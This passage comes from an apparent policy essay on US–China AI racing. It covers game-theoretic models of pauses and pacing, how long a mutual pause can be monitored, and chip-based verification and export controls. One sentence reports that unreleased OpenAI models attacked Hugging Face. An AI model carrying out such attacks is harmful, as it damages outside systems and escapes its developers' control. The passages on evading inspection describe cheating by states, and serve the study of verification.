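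*Putting Yourself Out There*, by Schram and Yoder, uses a more general model in which the rising state chooses how far to challenge the existing order and the declining state chooses how hard to respond. It also finds that limited countermeasures prevent war and let the rising state show what it wants by holding back. Few leaders seem to have used containment to learn a rival's intentions. Yoder's *The Uncertainty of Decline* found that leaders in four historical cases were largely unaware that limited opposition could reveal them.

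These models seem to support building a lead and keeping export controls while talking to China. But Yoder calls his hedge "unconditional" because the containment continues even if the rising state cooperates. A hedged strategy, by contrast, has to assure China that complying will bring relief. The more relief China gets, though, the more it gains by pretending not to seek dominance if it does.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a security-seeking China would lose 2 by complying and a dominance-seeking China would lose 6, because it would give up chances that the security-seeker did not want. If compliance brought relief from export controls worth 10, both would comply, and Washington could not tell them apart. If the relief were worth 1, neither would comply. If it were worth 4, only the security-seeker would. This is an argument for lifting some of the export controls in return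 for Chinese restraint, but not all of them at once. Amodei's plan would lift none of them, although an American slowdown would still be worth something to China.

It is also debatable which country is rising. Yoder's model suits a China that is catching up, but the entente strategy is supposed to widen the American lead until China has little choice but to accept the coalition's terms. The United States would then be the rising power, and Chinese leaders would have to guess what it would do once China could no longer catch up. By Yoder's reasoning, they should be wary of American promises made before that point.

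A dishonest rival can fake good behaviour more easily when a public offer defines it precisely. Haynes and Yoder, in *Offsetting Uncertainty*, show that two states can have more reason to behave honestly when neither knows what the other would count as cooperation. Washington could therefore keep quiet about which Chinese actions would reassure it most. But it could hardly keep the terms of an AI slowdown vague, because China would need to know them to comply.

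### Rivals that fit neither type

Real governments are harder to classify than the states in these models. Yoder (2026) criticises the usual division into security-seeking and greedy states, because two states that both want more than security can still have compatible aims, such as the same changes to the world economy. A state's aims can also suit a rival on one issue and threaten it on another.

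Yoder lists four possible motives for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping and national identity. The United States has good reason to worry about military power and shipping, but much less about the other two. A China with hostile aims would also claim a harmless motive, so China's stated motive is weak evidence of its real one. AI raises the same difficulty. China might refuse a slowdown because it wants AI in its factories and hospitals, as Chan's account of its policy suggests, or because it wants military supremacy. It would probably give the first reason in either case.

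Even a China that wants only security might refuse. Yoder points out that most ways of showing good intentions are risky for honest states too, because military restraint leaves them more exposed. If China slowed its AI development and the United States secretly did not, China would be less safe, whatever its aims.

Acceptance can also mislead, because a state seeking dominance may sign an agreement to gain time. Yoder argues that signing an arms control agreement is good evidence of a state's intentions only if the terms favour the other side, since a hostile state might otherwise sign because it expects to gain. If Chinese leaders expected to fall further behind, they would have reason to welcome a mutual pause whatever their aims. If they expected to overtake the United States soon, a pause would be a large sacrifice for a state seeking dominance, so acceptance would be much more reassuring.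 McGuire's plan to widen the lead before seeking limits could therefore make China more likely to agree but make its agreement weaker evidence of its intentions. That would matter less if, as he expects, the United States could catch any cheating.

Intentions can also change after an agreement. In the earlier example, China's acceptance raised p to 0.89, high enough for the United States to stop hedging. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a security-seeking China later turns to dominance, p falls to 0.80 and hedging is best again. Washington therefore has reason to keep some of its lead even if China's acceptance is convincing. Chinese leaders can make the same calculation about the United States, whose intentions may change after a presidential election.

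Chinese leaders may also disagree among themselves, and an offer could affect which side wins the argument. Officials who want restraint could cite the offer as proof that a deal is possible, while their opponents could cite the export controls. The odds that China seeks security would then depend partly on Washington's actions, which the simple example does not allow for.

### If both countries fear the same disaster

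Intentions would matter less if each country thought the race itself might destroy it. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue this in *Against racing to AGI*, using a simple game in which two countries each choose whether to race towards artificial general intelligence.

They begin with the payoffs as a supporter of racing would see them. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They then make three changes:

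- They cut the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1. A race leaves less time for safety research and for society to adapt, and it could make nuclear war more likely, for example by helping one side locate the other's missile submarines.
- They cut the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring lasting control over others. Rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, and the leader could lose control of its own AI.
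- They raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation and perhaps of carefully designed deterrence.

The result is a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. Even a government that would like to dominate the world now has a reason to cooperate, since it values mutual restraint more than winning a race.

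Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, and the order depends on the last change. After the first two changes, racing alone ties with mutual restraint, and racing is still never the worse choice. Their conclusion therefore holds only if cooperation brings real benefits, and they accept that cooperation would need verification and enforcement. They take no position on whether to race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because racing by one country makes its rival more likely to race.

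Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before self-interested countries would pause. Their May paper models a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A country that races goes faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. A country that pauses can still win, more slowly and with no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs each country C, which can be greater than 1. The model has four possible outcomes:

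- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe.
- **Trust:** both would rather pause together than race together, but each will pause only if it expects the other to.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause because the danger outweighs what they could gain by racing.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

A country will answer a pause with a pause if C is at least LW(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1. L is its chance of losing if both countries follow the same policy, and W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. The safety level of a racing country, s, is 0.85, and B measures how much racing improves a country's chances of winning. Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built makes B smaller, which lowers the C needed for a country to match a pause.

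Suppose the countries are level, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is at the lower of the paper's two settings. C is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good a safe victory would be. If C is below about 1.6, both countries race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause is stable but depends on trust. Above about 8.9, trust stops mattering because each country would pause even if the other raced.

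The 15% figure is Roussel and colleagues' judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk were 5%, the level at which a joint pause becomes possible would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9. In the model, pausing removes the danger entirely, which makes a pause look better than it probably would be.

Both countries in this model have the same preferences, so any difference in their behaviour comes from their positions in the race. If the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning when both follow the same policy, it will pause even against a racing rival once C reaches about 1. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7. Between those values, the laggard takes advantage of the frontrunner's caution, and Americans could easily mistake this for a desire to dominate. A wide American lead would make a pause easier for the United States but harder for China, which casts doubt on McGuire's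 prediction that a wider gap would make China more willing to accept limits. However, the model leaves out American retaliation, an important part of his plan.

The game is also played only once, so neither country can respond to its rival's last move. In the game, both countries consider catastrophe equally bad, but in reality each government acts on its own estimate of the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters by researchers, American opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and new safety institutes in several countries. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and most of the evidence is Western, so it shows little about what Chinese leaders believe.

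Chinese leaders' beliefs about the danger of AI could matter as much as their ambitions. In the invented example, the hedge scored 50 against a dominance-seeking China, compared with 60 for competing alone. If such a China feared catastrophe enough to keep to a mutual slowdown, the hedge might score more than 60. Hedging would then beat competing alone whatever the value of p, provided that a security-seeking China also believed the offer. If Chinese leaders thought the danger was small, the original scores would still apply. Washington cannot do much to change a rival's wish for dominance, but it can give Chinese experts evidence of how dangerous the most advanced American models have been, and let them check it.

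## When does matching a rival's pace keep both sides restrained?

Even a selfish country can have reason to hold back in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because its rival can retaliate in later rounds, which is impossible if they play only once. Tit-for-tat pacing relies on this prospect of retaliation. Lifland and colleagues suggest building it into their proposed cap on risk, which the government would tighten if China adopted similar rules and loosen if China sped up. Such a policy can keep both countries restrained only if each can see accurately what the other is doing, and soon enough to respond.

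### Misread moves

In the usual version of the repeated game, each player gets 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. With AI, cooperating means keeping to a slow pace and defecting means racing. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of this game around 1980, tit-for-tat beat far more elaborate programs.

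Suppose a player races once against tit-for-tat and then slows down again. It gets 5 points in the first round and 0 in the second, while steady restraint would have brought 3 in each. It gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, so racing once brings no net gain if the player values a point in the next round at least two-thirds as much as a point now. Economists call this relative value the discount factor.

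Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose both countries are holding back, and American intelligence wrongly reports that China has sped up. The United States speeds up in reply. China sees this real acceleration and speeds up in the next round, when the United States has already slowed down again. The two countries then take turns racing until someone makes another mistake, which might restore cooperation or set them both racing at once.

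If the mistakes continue at any steady rate, two tit-for-tat players eventually spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible combinations of moves. Each cooperates only half the time and averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3. Two players choosing their moves by coin toss would score the same, a comparison that *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* also makes. A lower error rate only delays this decline. If each player gets 1% of its moves wrong, the chance that it cooperates falls to about 75% after 34 rounds and 57% after 100.

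Forgiving some defections undoes most of the damage that errors cause. In 1992, as the philosopher Patrick Grim recounts, Nowak and Sigmund showed that "generous tit for tat" does better than the strict version when players make errors. The generous version almost always repays cooperation but lets about one defection in three go unpunished. If two such players get 1% of their moves wrong, each still cooperates about 97% of the time.

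Forgiving much more than this would invite cheating. A player that defects once gains 2 points, and it loses 3 points only if the other retaliates. When the chance of retaliation is two-thirds, a perfectly patient player breaks even. A less patient player gains by defecting at that rate, so its rival has to retaliate more often. At a discount factor of 0.9, a country can safely forgive at most about one defection in four.

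Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, discuss two other remedies. Under contrition, a player that defected by accident accepts its punishment without retaliating. Under Pavlov, a player changes its move whenever the last one had a poor result. Contrition might help if an American company broke a limit without the government's knowledge and Washington then admitted it. It would not help with a misreading, because a country that wrongly believes its rival cheated sees its own retaliation as justified.

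Countries would probably often misread each other's pace in AI. A new model reflects research done months earlier, so a country that judged its rival's pace by the rival's latest release could be responding to a pace the rival had already abandoned.

### Cheating that takes time to notice

A secret programme may run for months before anyone outside notices it. Suppose a country responds to cheating by racing forever, which is the harshest retaliation the game allows. Let d be the discount factor and n the number of rounds before the response. The cheater gets 5 points in each of the first n rounds and 1 point in every round after that. With discounting, this equals a steady 5 − 4dⁿ points a round, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. Cheating therefore gains nothing as long as dⁿ is at least 0.5.

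At a discount factor of 0.9, matching can keep both sides restrained if cheating stays hidden for six rounds (0.9⁶ is 0.53), but not seven (0.9⁷ is 0.48). At 0.95, the limit is 13 rounds.

Tit-for-tat tolerates much less secrecy because its punishment is milder. By similar reasoning, dⁿ must be at least two-thirds, which allows three hidden rounds when d is 0.9. Delay also leaves less room for forgiveness. The victim can forgive about 26% of defections if it responds after one round, but only 9% if it responds after three. Forgiving even 9% would help a good deal with honest mistakes, since each country would still cooperate about 90% of the time at a 1% error rate.

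Permanent retaliation deters hidden cheating better, but a single false alarm can end the agreement for good. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, a study of strategies under noise, found that errors inevitably turn a permanent retaliator into a player that always defects. If each country makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, there is an even chance that permanent racing has begun by about round 35. When countries can't tell a secret programme from a false report, a severe response may destroy an agreement that both were keeping, while a mild one may make cheating worthwhile.

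### When racing endangers both sides

The prisoner's dilemma also leaves out the danger that a race poses to both sides. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this danger with two competing AI firms. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between zero (a pause) and one (a race). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. While the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. As the gap between that capability and the threshold widens, the risk stays the same or grows.

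A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the safety threshold worth exactly what it is worth in the model. They look for equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies that neither firm would want to leave on its own, and find three regions:

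- **Low danger**, with an effective hazard below (1 − g)(α − β). Racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level at the threshold cannot sustain a permanent safe pace.
- **Intermediate danger**, between that value and (1 − g)α. Racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- **High danger**, above (1 − g)α. Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless of what happens no longer is.

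The lower boundary is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of keeping pace with safety. If the danger is smaller than that, racing together is more profitable. The upper boundary is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the danger is greater than that, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

The boundaries are lower when safety research moves faster. With α at 2 and β at 1, they are 0.5 and 1 if safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it advances at nine-tenths of that speed. Faster safety research therefore makes the technology less dangerous and also gives firms less to gain by outrunning the research.

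In the intermediate region, the outcome can depend on what the leader expects its rival to do. In one example, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3396 per unit of its current profits if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races too. The difference is under 2%, but it is enough to make the leader race. The leader would slow down if it expected the rival to keep a safe pace after catching up.

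### The side behind keeps racing

In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the firms move together only when they are level. If one is ahead, it slows to the speed of safety research, or stops if it is already above the threshold. The follower races at full speed until it catches up, and then both keep to a safe pace. The follower has no reason to slow down sooner, because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so catching up adds to the follower's profits without adding to the danger.

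Tit-for-tat pacing has a serious problem when one country is ahead. A leader that copied the follower's last speed would race because the follower was racing, and the two would never both slow down. They would do better to agree on a capability ceiling and let the follower keep advancing until it reached that ceiling.

It would also be hard for Washington to accept. Bessent objected to a pause because China would not pause, but in this equilibrium even a follower that is willing to cooperate later doesn't pause. The leader can't distinguish that follower from a rival that means to race forever until it has given up its lead. Countries could avoid this problem with an enforceable agreement that also held the follower back, but the model does not include one.

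An offer of restraint is more likely to work early. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing even in the pacing equilibrium, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and would itself be dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh write about firms and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms in their model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society, as governments presumably would. But a government may value a military lead more than a company values market share.

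### Models that nobody outside can see

In another version of the model, a firm keeps a new system secret for a fixed time before releasing it. A firm that secretly starts racing therefore has that long before its rival can respond. If the delay is six months and safety research advances at half of full speed, the cheating firm ends up with a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

Pacing fails at any delay when the danger is low, and can last at any delay when the danger is high. In between, it lasts only if the delay is below a limit that rises with the danger. Suppose the danger is constant whenever capabilities are above the threshold. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, raising the danger from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly triples the longest delay at which pacing can last. A shorter delay can make restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because racing is also an equilibrium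 at every delay.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to embedded evaluators from METR, a group that tests AI models. Anthropic has promised such access. This is harder between two countries. China would learn about American progress from outside evaluators at American companies only if it trusted them, and Chinese companies seem to be keeping more of their best work private. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that hidden systems do no harm until release, which is too optimistic, since unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July.

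Faster news can even make agreement harder, at least for a while. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay, and suspects that the other may never stop. In one example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, but the race is so dangerous that even this may be enough to make stopping worthwhile.

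The firms can still stop together on an agreed date if news of a stop takes, on average, more than about 2.3 times as long to arrive as the race would be expected to take to end in disaster, because waiting for proof would then be too dangerous. If news arrives somewhat faster, each firm prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow is worthwhile only if the average delay is less than about 0.56 times the expected time to disaster. These numbers come from invented inputs, but the temptation to wait for proof is a real problem for a standing offer. If inspections could confirm a Chinese pause within a few months, American officials might want to see one before starting their own, and Chinese officials might reason the same way.

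### How long a mutual pause can last

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), the economist Gan estimated how long two unequal countries could keep up a mutual pause. In his model, the leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower is six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader.

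Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. When the gap is wide, the follower has a lot to learn from the leader and moves quickly. If the leader stops, the gap narrows, there is less left to learn, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. A simplified version of the model, in which research speeds stay constant, gives the catch-up time as

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

where G is the gap when the leader stops, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. In Gan's main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that was only six months ahead. About 81% of its progress at the start comes from diffusion.

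Suppose both countries agree to pause for 36 months while safety research continues. If the follower secretly breaks the agreement, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. The leader's response window is the time it has to find out and begin restarting. At the start of the pause, this is 12 months minus any time the restart takes.

Gan then asks whether both governments would want to keep the agreement. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A successful secret advance gives 3.2 to the country that makes it and 0.6 to the other. If monitoring exposes the advance in time, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff of 1.

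A 32% chance of detection within the window is enough, because a country that cheats then has a 32% chance of getting 1 and a 68% chance of getting 3.2. That averages 2.5, no more than it gets by complying. But a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same 32%, and each country has to pay for it. Neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the expense uses up the whole gain when the window falls to 6.89 months, which he calls the critical window.

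The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply perfectly. Neither trains stronger models, so the gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips and data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After two years, each country would have 16 times as much computing power, so a secret programme could do research four times as fast as at the start.

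| Month of the pause | Time for a secret programme to catch up | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time reaches the critical value at month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer choose to pay for the agreement. That date moves up to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. Computing power that doubled every three months would also move the date up to month 10.9.

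The agreement could last longer, until month 25.5, if the follower also had to match the leader's safety research, because cooperation would then be less risky and therefore more valuable to both. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start.

The example ends at month 31.8 because a follower that started cheating later could not catch up before the scheduled restart. Gan's equations imply that in a longer pause, cooperation at half the monitoring cost would fail after about three years, which is too soon for the five-year pause in *Plan A*. By the end of the fourth year, a secret programme could reach the frozen frontier in about two months.

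A five-year pause would therefore need much cheaper monitoring, a very fast response, or limits on computing power as well as on research. Limiting computing power would address the cause of the problem, since in Gan's model the window shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. Lifland and colleagues also warn that unused computing power would pile up like "dry tinder" during an international pause, and that AI could then advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed.

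### How far to trust the dates

Gan's dates depend on inputs that nobody has measured. He took four targets from Lifland and colleagues, who had offered them as rough judgements: the six-month gap, the 12-month catch-up time, the 18-month period of full-speed progress and the 75% risk of catastrophe along the way. He assumed the growth of computing power, the returns to research and the cost of monitoring. He also chose the values that governments place on survival and on strategic control, and says no evidence guides them. The model produces the 81% share for diffusion, but only because he fitted the model to the assumed gap and catch-up time.

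He also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a strategic defeat, which may be too pessimistic. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. A secret advance is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because it allows a successful military or cyber attack.

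Other assumptions may make the agreement look more durable than it is. For example, Gan holds the leader's chance to cheat constant, so the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the limit comes at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

The threat to restart also has to be credible. Fear of disaster gives countries a reason to agree to a pause, but if they fear a race too much, they may not carry out the threat that enforces it. In the main example, the governments think a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. In Gan's simulation, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk. A leader that believed this figure would rather let the follower get ahead than join the race, so the follower would have nothing to fear from detection. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work,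 and the countries can then sustain cooperation until month 10.4.

These problems make the exact months unreliable. The finding that the window shrinks is much more reliable, because it depends only on a fixed gap and a growing capacity to close it. Gan varied the follower's computing power, the two countries' stakes and the definition of a decisive lead, and the window still shrank in every case where one existed.

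### When one country slows down by itself

A country that adopts pacing rules without an agreement could make the world less safe, even if the rules make its own companies safer. Gan simulated several American-style rules while the follower kept racing, assuming that the follower builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. The results depend heavily on what happens when the first country reaches the most advanced level. In his main case, the danger from both countries then ends, perhaps because the first can use its AI to contain the other's. In the alternative, the second country's development stays dangerous until it reaches that level too.

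| Leader's policy while the follower races | Risk of global catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if both countries have to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capabilities research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models may help with AI research | 87% | 97% |

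The risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68%. But both slow the leader most in the late stages, when the technology is most dangerous. The follower can then catch up with systems that are equally powerful but less safe, and the world is exposed to both sides' systems for longer. Fixed limits on computing power avoid much of this problem because they spread the delay more evenly.

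Lifland and colleagues prefer the risk ceiling to fixed limits because it slows companies down late, when they think extra time is most valuable. They are right if everyone slows down, but Gan's result shows how the same rule could fail if China does not. Gan simulated only part of their proposal, though. He kept the ceiling fixed while the follower raced, whereas they would loosen theirs if China sped up. The comparison therefore supports matching, provided Washington notices the acceleration in time.

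In the last column, which assumes that an American success would not make Chinese AI safe, even a year-long American pause lowers the global risk only from 99% to 94%. The risk then depends almost entirely on China's own safety work. If China learned about safety as quickly as the United States does at full speed, the same pause would lower the risk to 62%. Under this assumption, sharing safety research with China would do far more good than staying ahead of it.

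### What a lead is worth to the side that holds back

The time a country has to respond to cheating depends on its rival's computing power as well as the size of its lead. In Gan's model, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. That is shorter than the critical window, so an agreement could not begin at the assumed cost of monitoring.

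Export controls can therefore help an agreement by limiting the follower's own research, and better security can help by limiting what it learns from the leader. In Gan's simulations, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds about 1.5 months to the catch-up time, and halving diffusion from the leader adds about 2.9 months. He does not estimate the cost or feasibility of either. Still, if most of China's progress comes from American methods and models, protecting them may delay its catch-up as much as denying it chips.

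The present lead of about three months is half of what Gan assumes, so it looks thin by this standard. If catching up again took twice as long as the gap, the response window would be six months on the first day of a pause, already below the critical window of 6.89 months. Cheaper monitoring could make up for this, since halving its cost lowers the critical window to 3.45 months. A larger lead in unreleased models would help less than it seems, because a response window that depends on them is hard to plan around and gives Chinese leaders another reason for suspicion.

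A country that slows down alone uses up some of the lead that gives it time to respond, even if it stays ahead. Amodei would let the democracies slow down by as much as their lead allows, but in Gan's example, a leader that pauses alone for the full 12 months ends up level with its rival and has no time left to respond. A mutual pause agreed at that point could last about 12 months if a cheat needed a year of secret full-speed work to gain a decisive advantage, but it could not start if six months were enough.

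This favours getting China's agreement early, while the lead can still protect the country that keeps its word. In Gan's main case, a 12-month pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29% if the leader pauses alone, and to 27% if both countries pause. Chinese participation adds very little safety in the first year, but it preserves the American lead. The countries could then extend the pause for a second year, cutting the risk to about 7%, though at the assumed cost of monitoring they would need the matched safety research to get that far.

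## Can verification talks run alongside chip export controls?

An early agreement with China would help only if each country could check that the other was keeping it. Most verification plans start with AI chips, since training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and very few factories can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews the methods on the assumption that the cheat would be a government that could spend billions of dollars evading inspection.

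### From counting chips to checking what they compute

Each country would begin by declaring its AI data centres and registering the owner and location of every AI chip. Millions of these chips already exist, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. New chips are easier to trace because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could follow each chip from the plant to the data centre and record every sale. If they also tracked the machines that print such chips, they could probably prevent secret production for years.

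Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and look for a small random sample of the registered chips. If 5% of the chips at a site were missing, checking 59 would give a 95% chance of noticing, and if only 1% were missing, checking 299 would give the same chance. Between visits, cameras and exit controls would show whether anyone was moving chips out. Nuclear weapons treaties provide precedents for this kind of monitoring.

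Sampling cannot find chips that a country never declared, and a fairly small number may be enough to break a strict limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times the upper limit. If an Nvidia H100 chip does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 1,000 of them would reach the upper limit in 23 days. They would use about a megawatt of power, which is little for a data centre.

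The same 1,000 chips would need more than six years to reach a limit 100 times higher, which is closer to the scale of recent frontier models. A slowdown near the current frontier is therefore easier to check than a return to smaller models. But algorithms keep improving, so smaller numbers of hidden chips will come to matter.

Checking what the declared chips are computing is harder. A data centre could keep a log of its jobs, and inspectors would confirm enough of it to show that the remaining chip time was too short for a banned run. In the example above, such a run takes about 560,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of them. If the site spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to account for about 99.4%. They could confirm the log by repeating some of the jobs and comparing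 the results, but they would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak the code.

Another promising method limits how chips connect to one another. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but allow only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would have to see the wiring, but they wouldn't need to see the code.

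This method suits a limit on training better than a limit on automated AI research, the target of most American proposals to slow down. An AI system doing research spends much of its time reading, writing and planning, so from outside it can look much like a system serving customers. Inspectors need to know something about the work itself to tell them apart. Scher and colleagues would use legal bans, interviews and whistleblowers for their own restrictions on research.

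Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would also help to find undeclared chips. Agencies could study power grids, recruit informants and break into computer networks. Inspectors could make challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites the other country has not declared. Scher and Thiergart think agencies might detect a secret data centre with more than 50,000 AI chips but could easily miss a smaller one, so they treat intelligence as a backup to tracking chips. These methods might also expose American violations more easily than Chinese ones, because an engineer in California can report a violation at much less personal risk than one in Hangzhou.

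### What could start now

Governments could begin with registries, inspectors, cameras and interviews. The methods that require less access mostly need new or modified hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimated how long some of them would take to develop and put in place:

| Method | What it would do | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Record owners and locations | Under 1 year | Owners can leave chips out |
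| Timed signals between chips and known servers | Show roughly where each chip is | 2–4 years | A thief who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Seals and other signs of tampering | Show that someone has interfered with a chip | 1–5 years | Does not stop the interference |
| Expiring licences in existing chips' built-in software | Disable chips unless a regulator renews the licence | 1–3 years | Unlikely to stop a state without cameras or seals |
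| Trusted execution environments (sealed-off areas of a chip) | Run agreed tests on a model without exposing it | 1–4 years | Current versions may not withstand a state |
| FlexHEG (a secure processor attached to an AI chip) | Check or limit what the chip does without revealing the details | 2–5 years | Each side must trust that the other has not built in a back door |

They had low confidence in most of these figures, which assume political will comparable to America's after the September 11 attacks. The estimates run from the start of such an effort, so governments cannot simply subtract the two years that have passed since 2024. One simple version of FlexHEG might be quicker, perhaps taking one or two years to design and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips.

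An agreement in the next year or so would therefore depend on letting foreign inspectors into data centres. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their version of an agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. However, advances in AI could weaken it, and the political will was missing. Counting declared chips needs no new technology, so McGuire's view that no agreement with China can be verified is too strong in that case. It is closer to the truth for a limit on automated research.

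### How export controls affect the count

Export controls help with verification by keeping AI chips in fewer countries. As Scher and Thiergart point out, fewer governments then have to join an agreement. Controls on chip-making equipment also reduce the number of plants that inspectors must watch. But these advantages mostly concern third countries. A deal with China requires inspectors to find China's own chips, and the controls make some of those harder to find.

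A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an American chip can smuggle one, rent one abroad or use a Chinese chip. Smugglers falsify the records that inspectors would use to trace sales, and a company that declared a smuggled chip would be admitting to using it. Rented chips are often in third countries, whose governments would also have to let inspectors in. In November, the US government blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of the controls. Chinese chips come from plants that American inspectors can enter only if Beijing agrees.

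The effect of export controls on a secret Chinese AI programme depends on both the number of chips in China and the share that inspectors cannot find. Suppose China would have a million AI chips without controls and would hide 2%, or 20,000. If controls cut the total to 500,000 but raised the hidden share to 10%, China would have 50,000 hidden chips. Halving the total reduces the number of hidden chips only if the hidden share less than doubles. Nobody has published good figures for that share, so it isn't clear whether the actual controls have left China with more hidden chips or fewer.

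McGuire would reply that Washington should close the loopholes. He regards smuggling, cloud rental and legal purchases as policy failures that the government could correct, and successful enforcement would reduce both the total stock of chips and the hidden part of it. Rhodium Group agrees that any coherent policy, whether looser or tighter, has to stop smuggling and unregulated rental first. Verification has the same requirement, because inspectors cannot rely on a registry while unregistered chips keep entering China.

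China would still make its own chips under export controls. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls strengthen China's incentives to acquire AI capabilities by deepening the dependence on scarce resources that drives them. McGuire estimates that China will make only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. If the American total were equivalent to a million advanced chips, 2% would still be 20,000. Inspectors would do best to reach Chinese plants while output is small, because they could count new chips as they were made and would have fewer old ones to find.

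Looser controls would not bring all of China's demand back to traceable American chips. Tech Policy Press wrote in April 2026 that Beijing had reportedly decided to approve purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips only in exceptional circumstances. The Chinese government wants a domestic chip industry for its own reasons, and it now has evidence that Washington can cut off foreign supplies.

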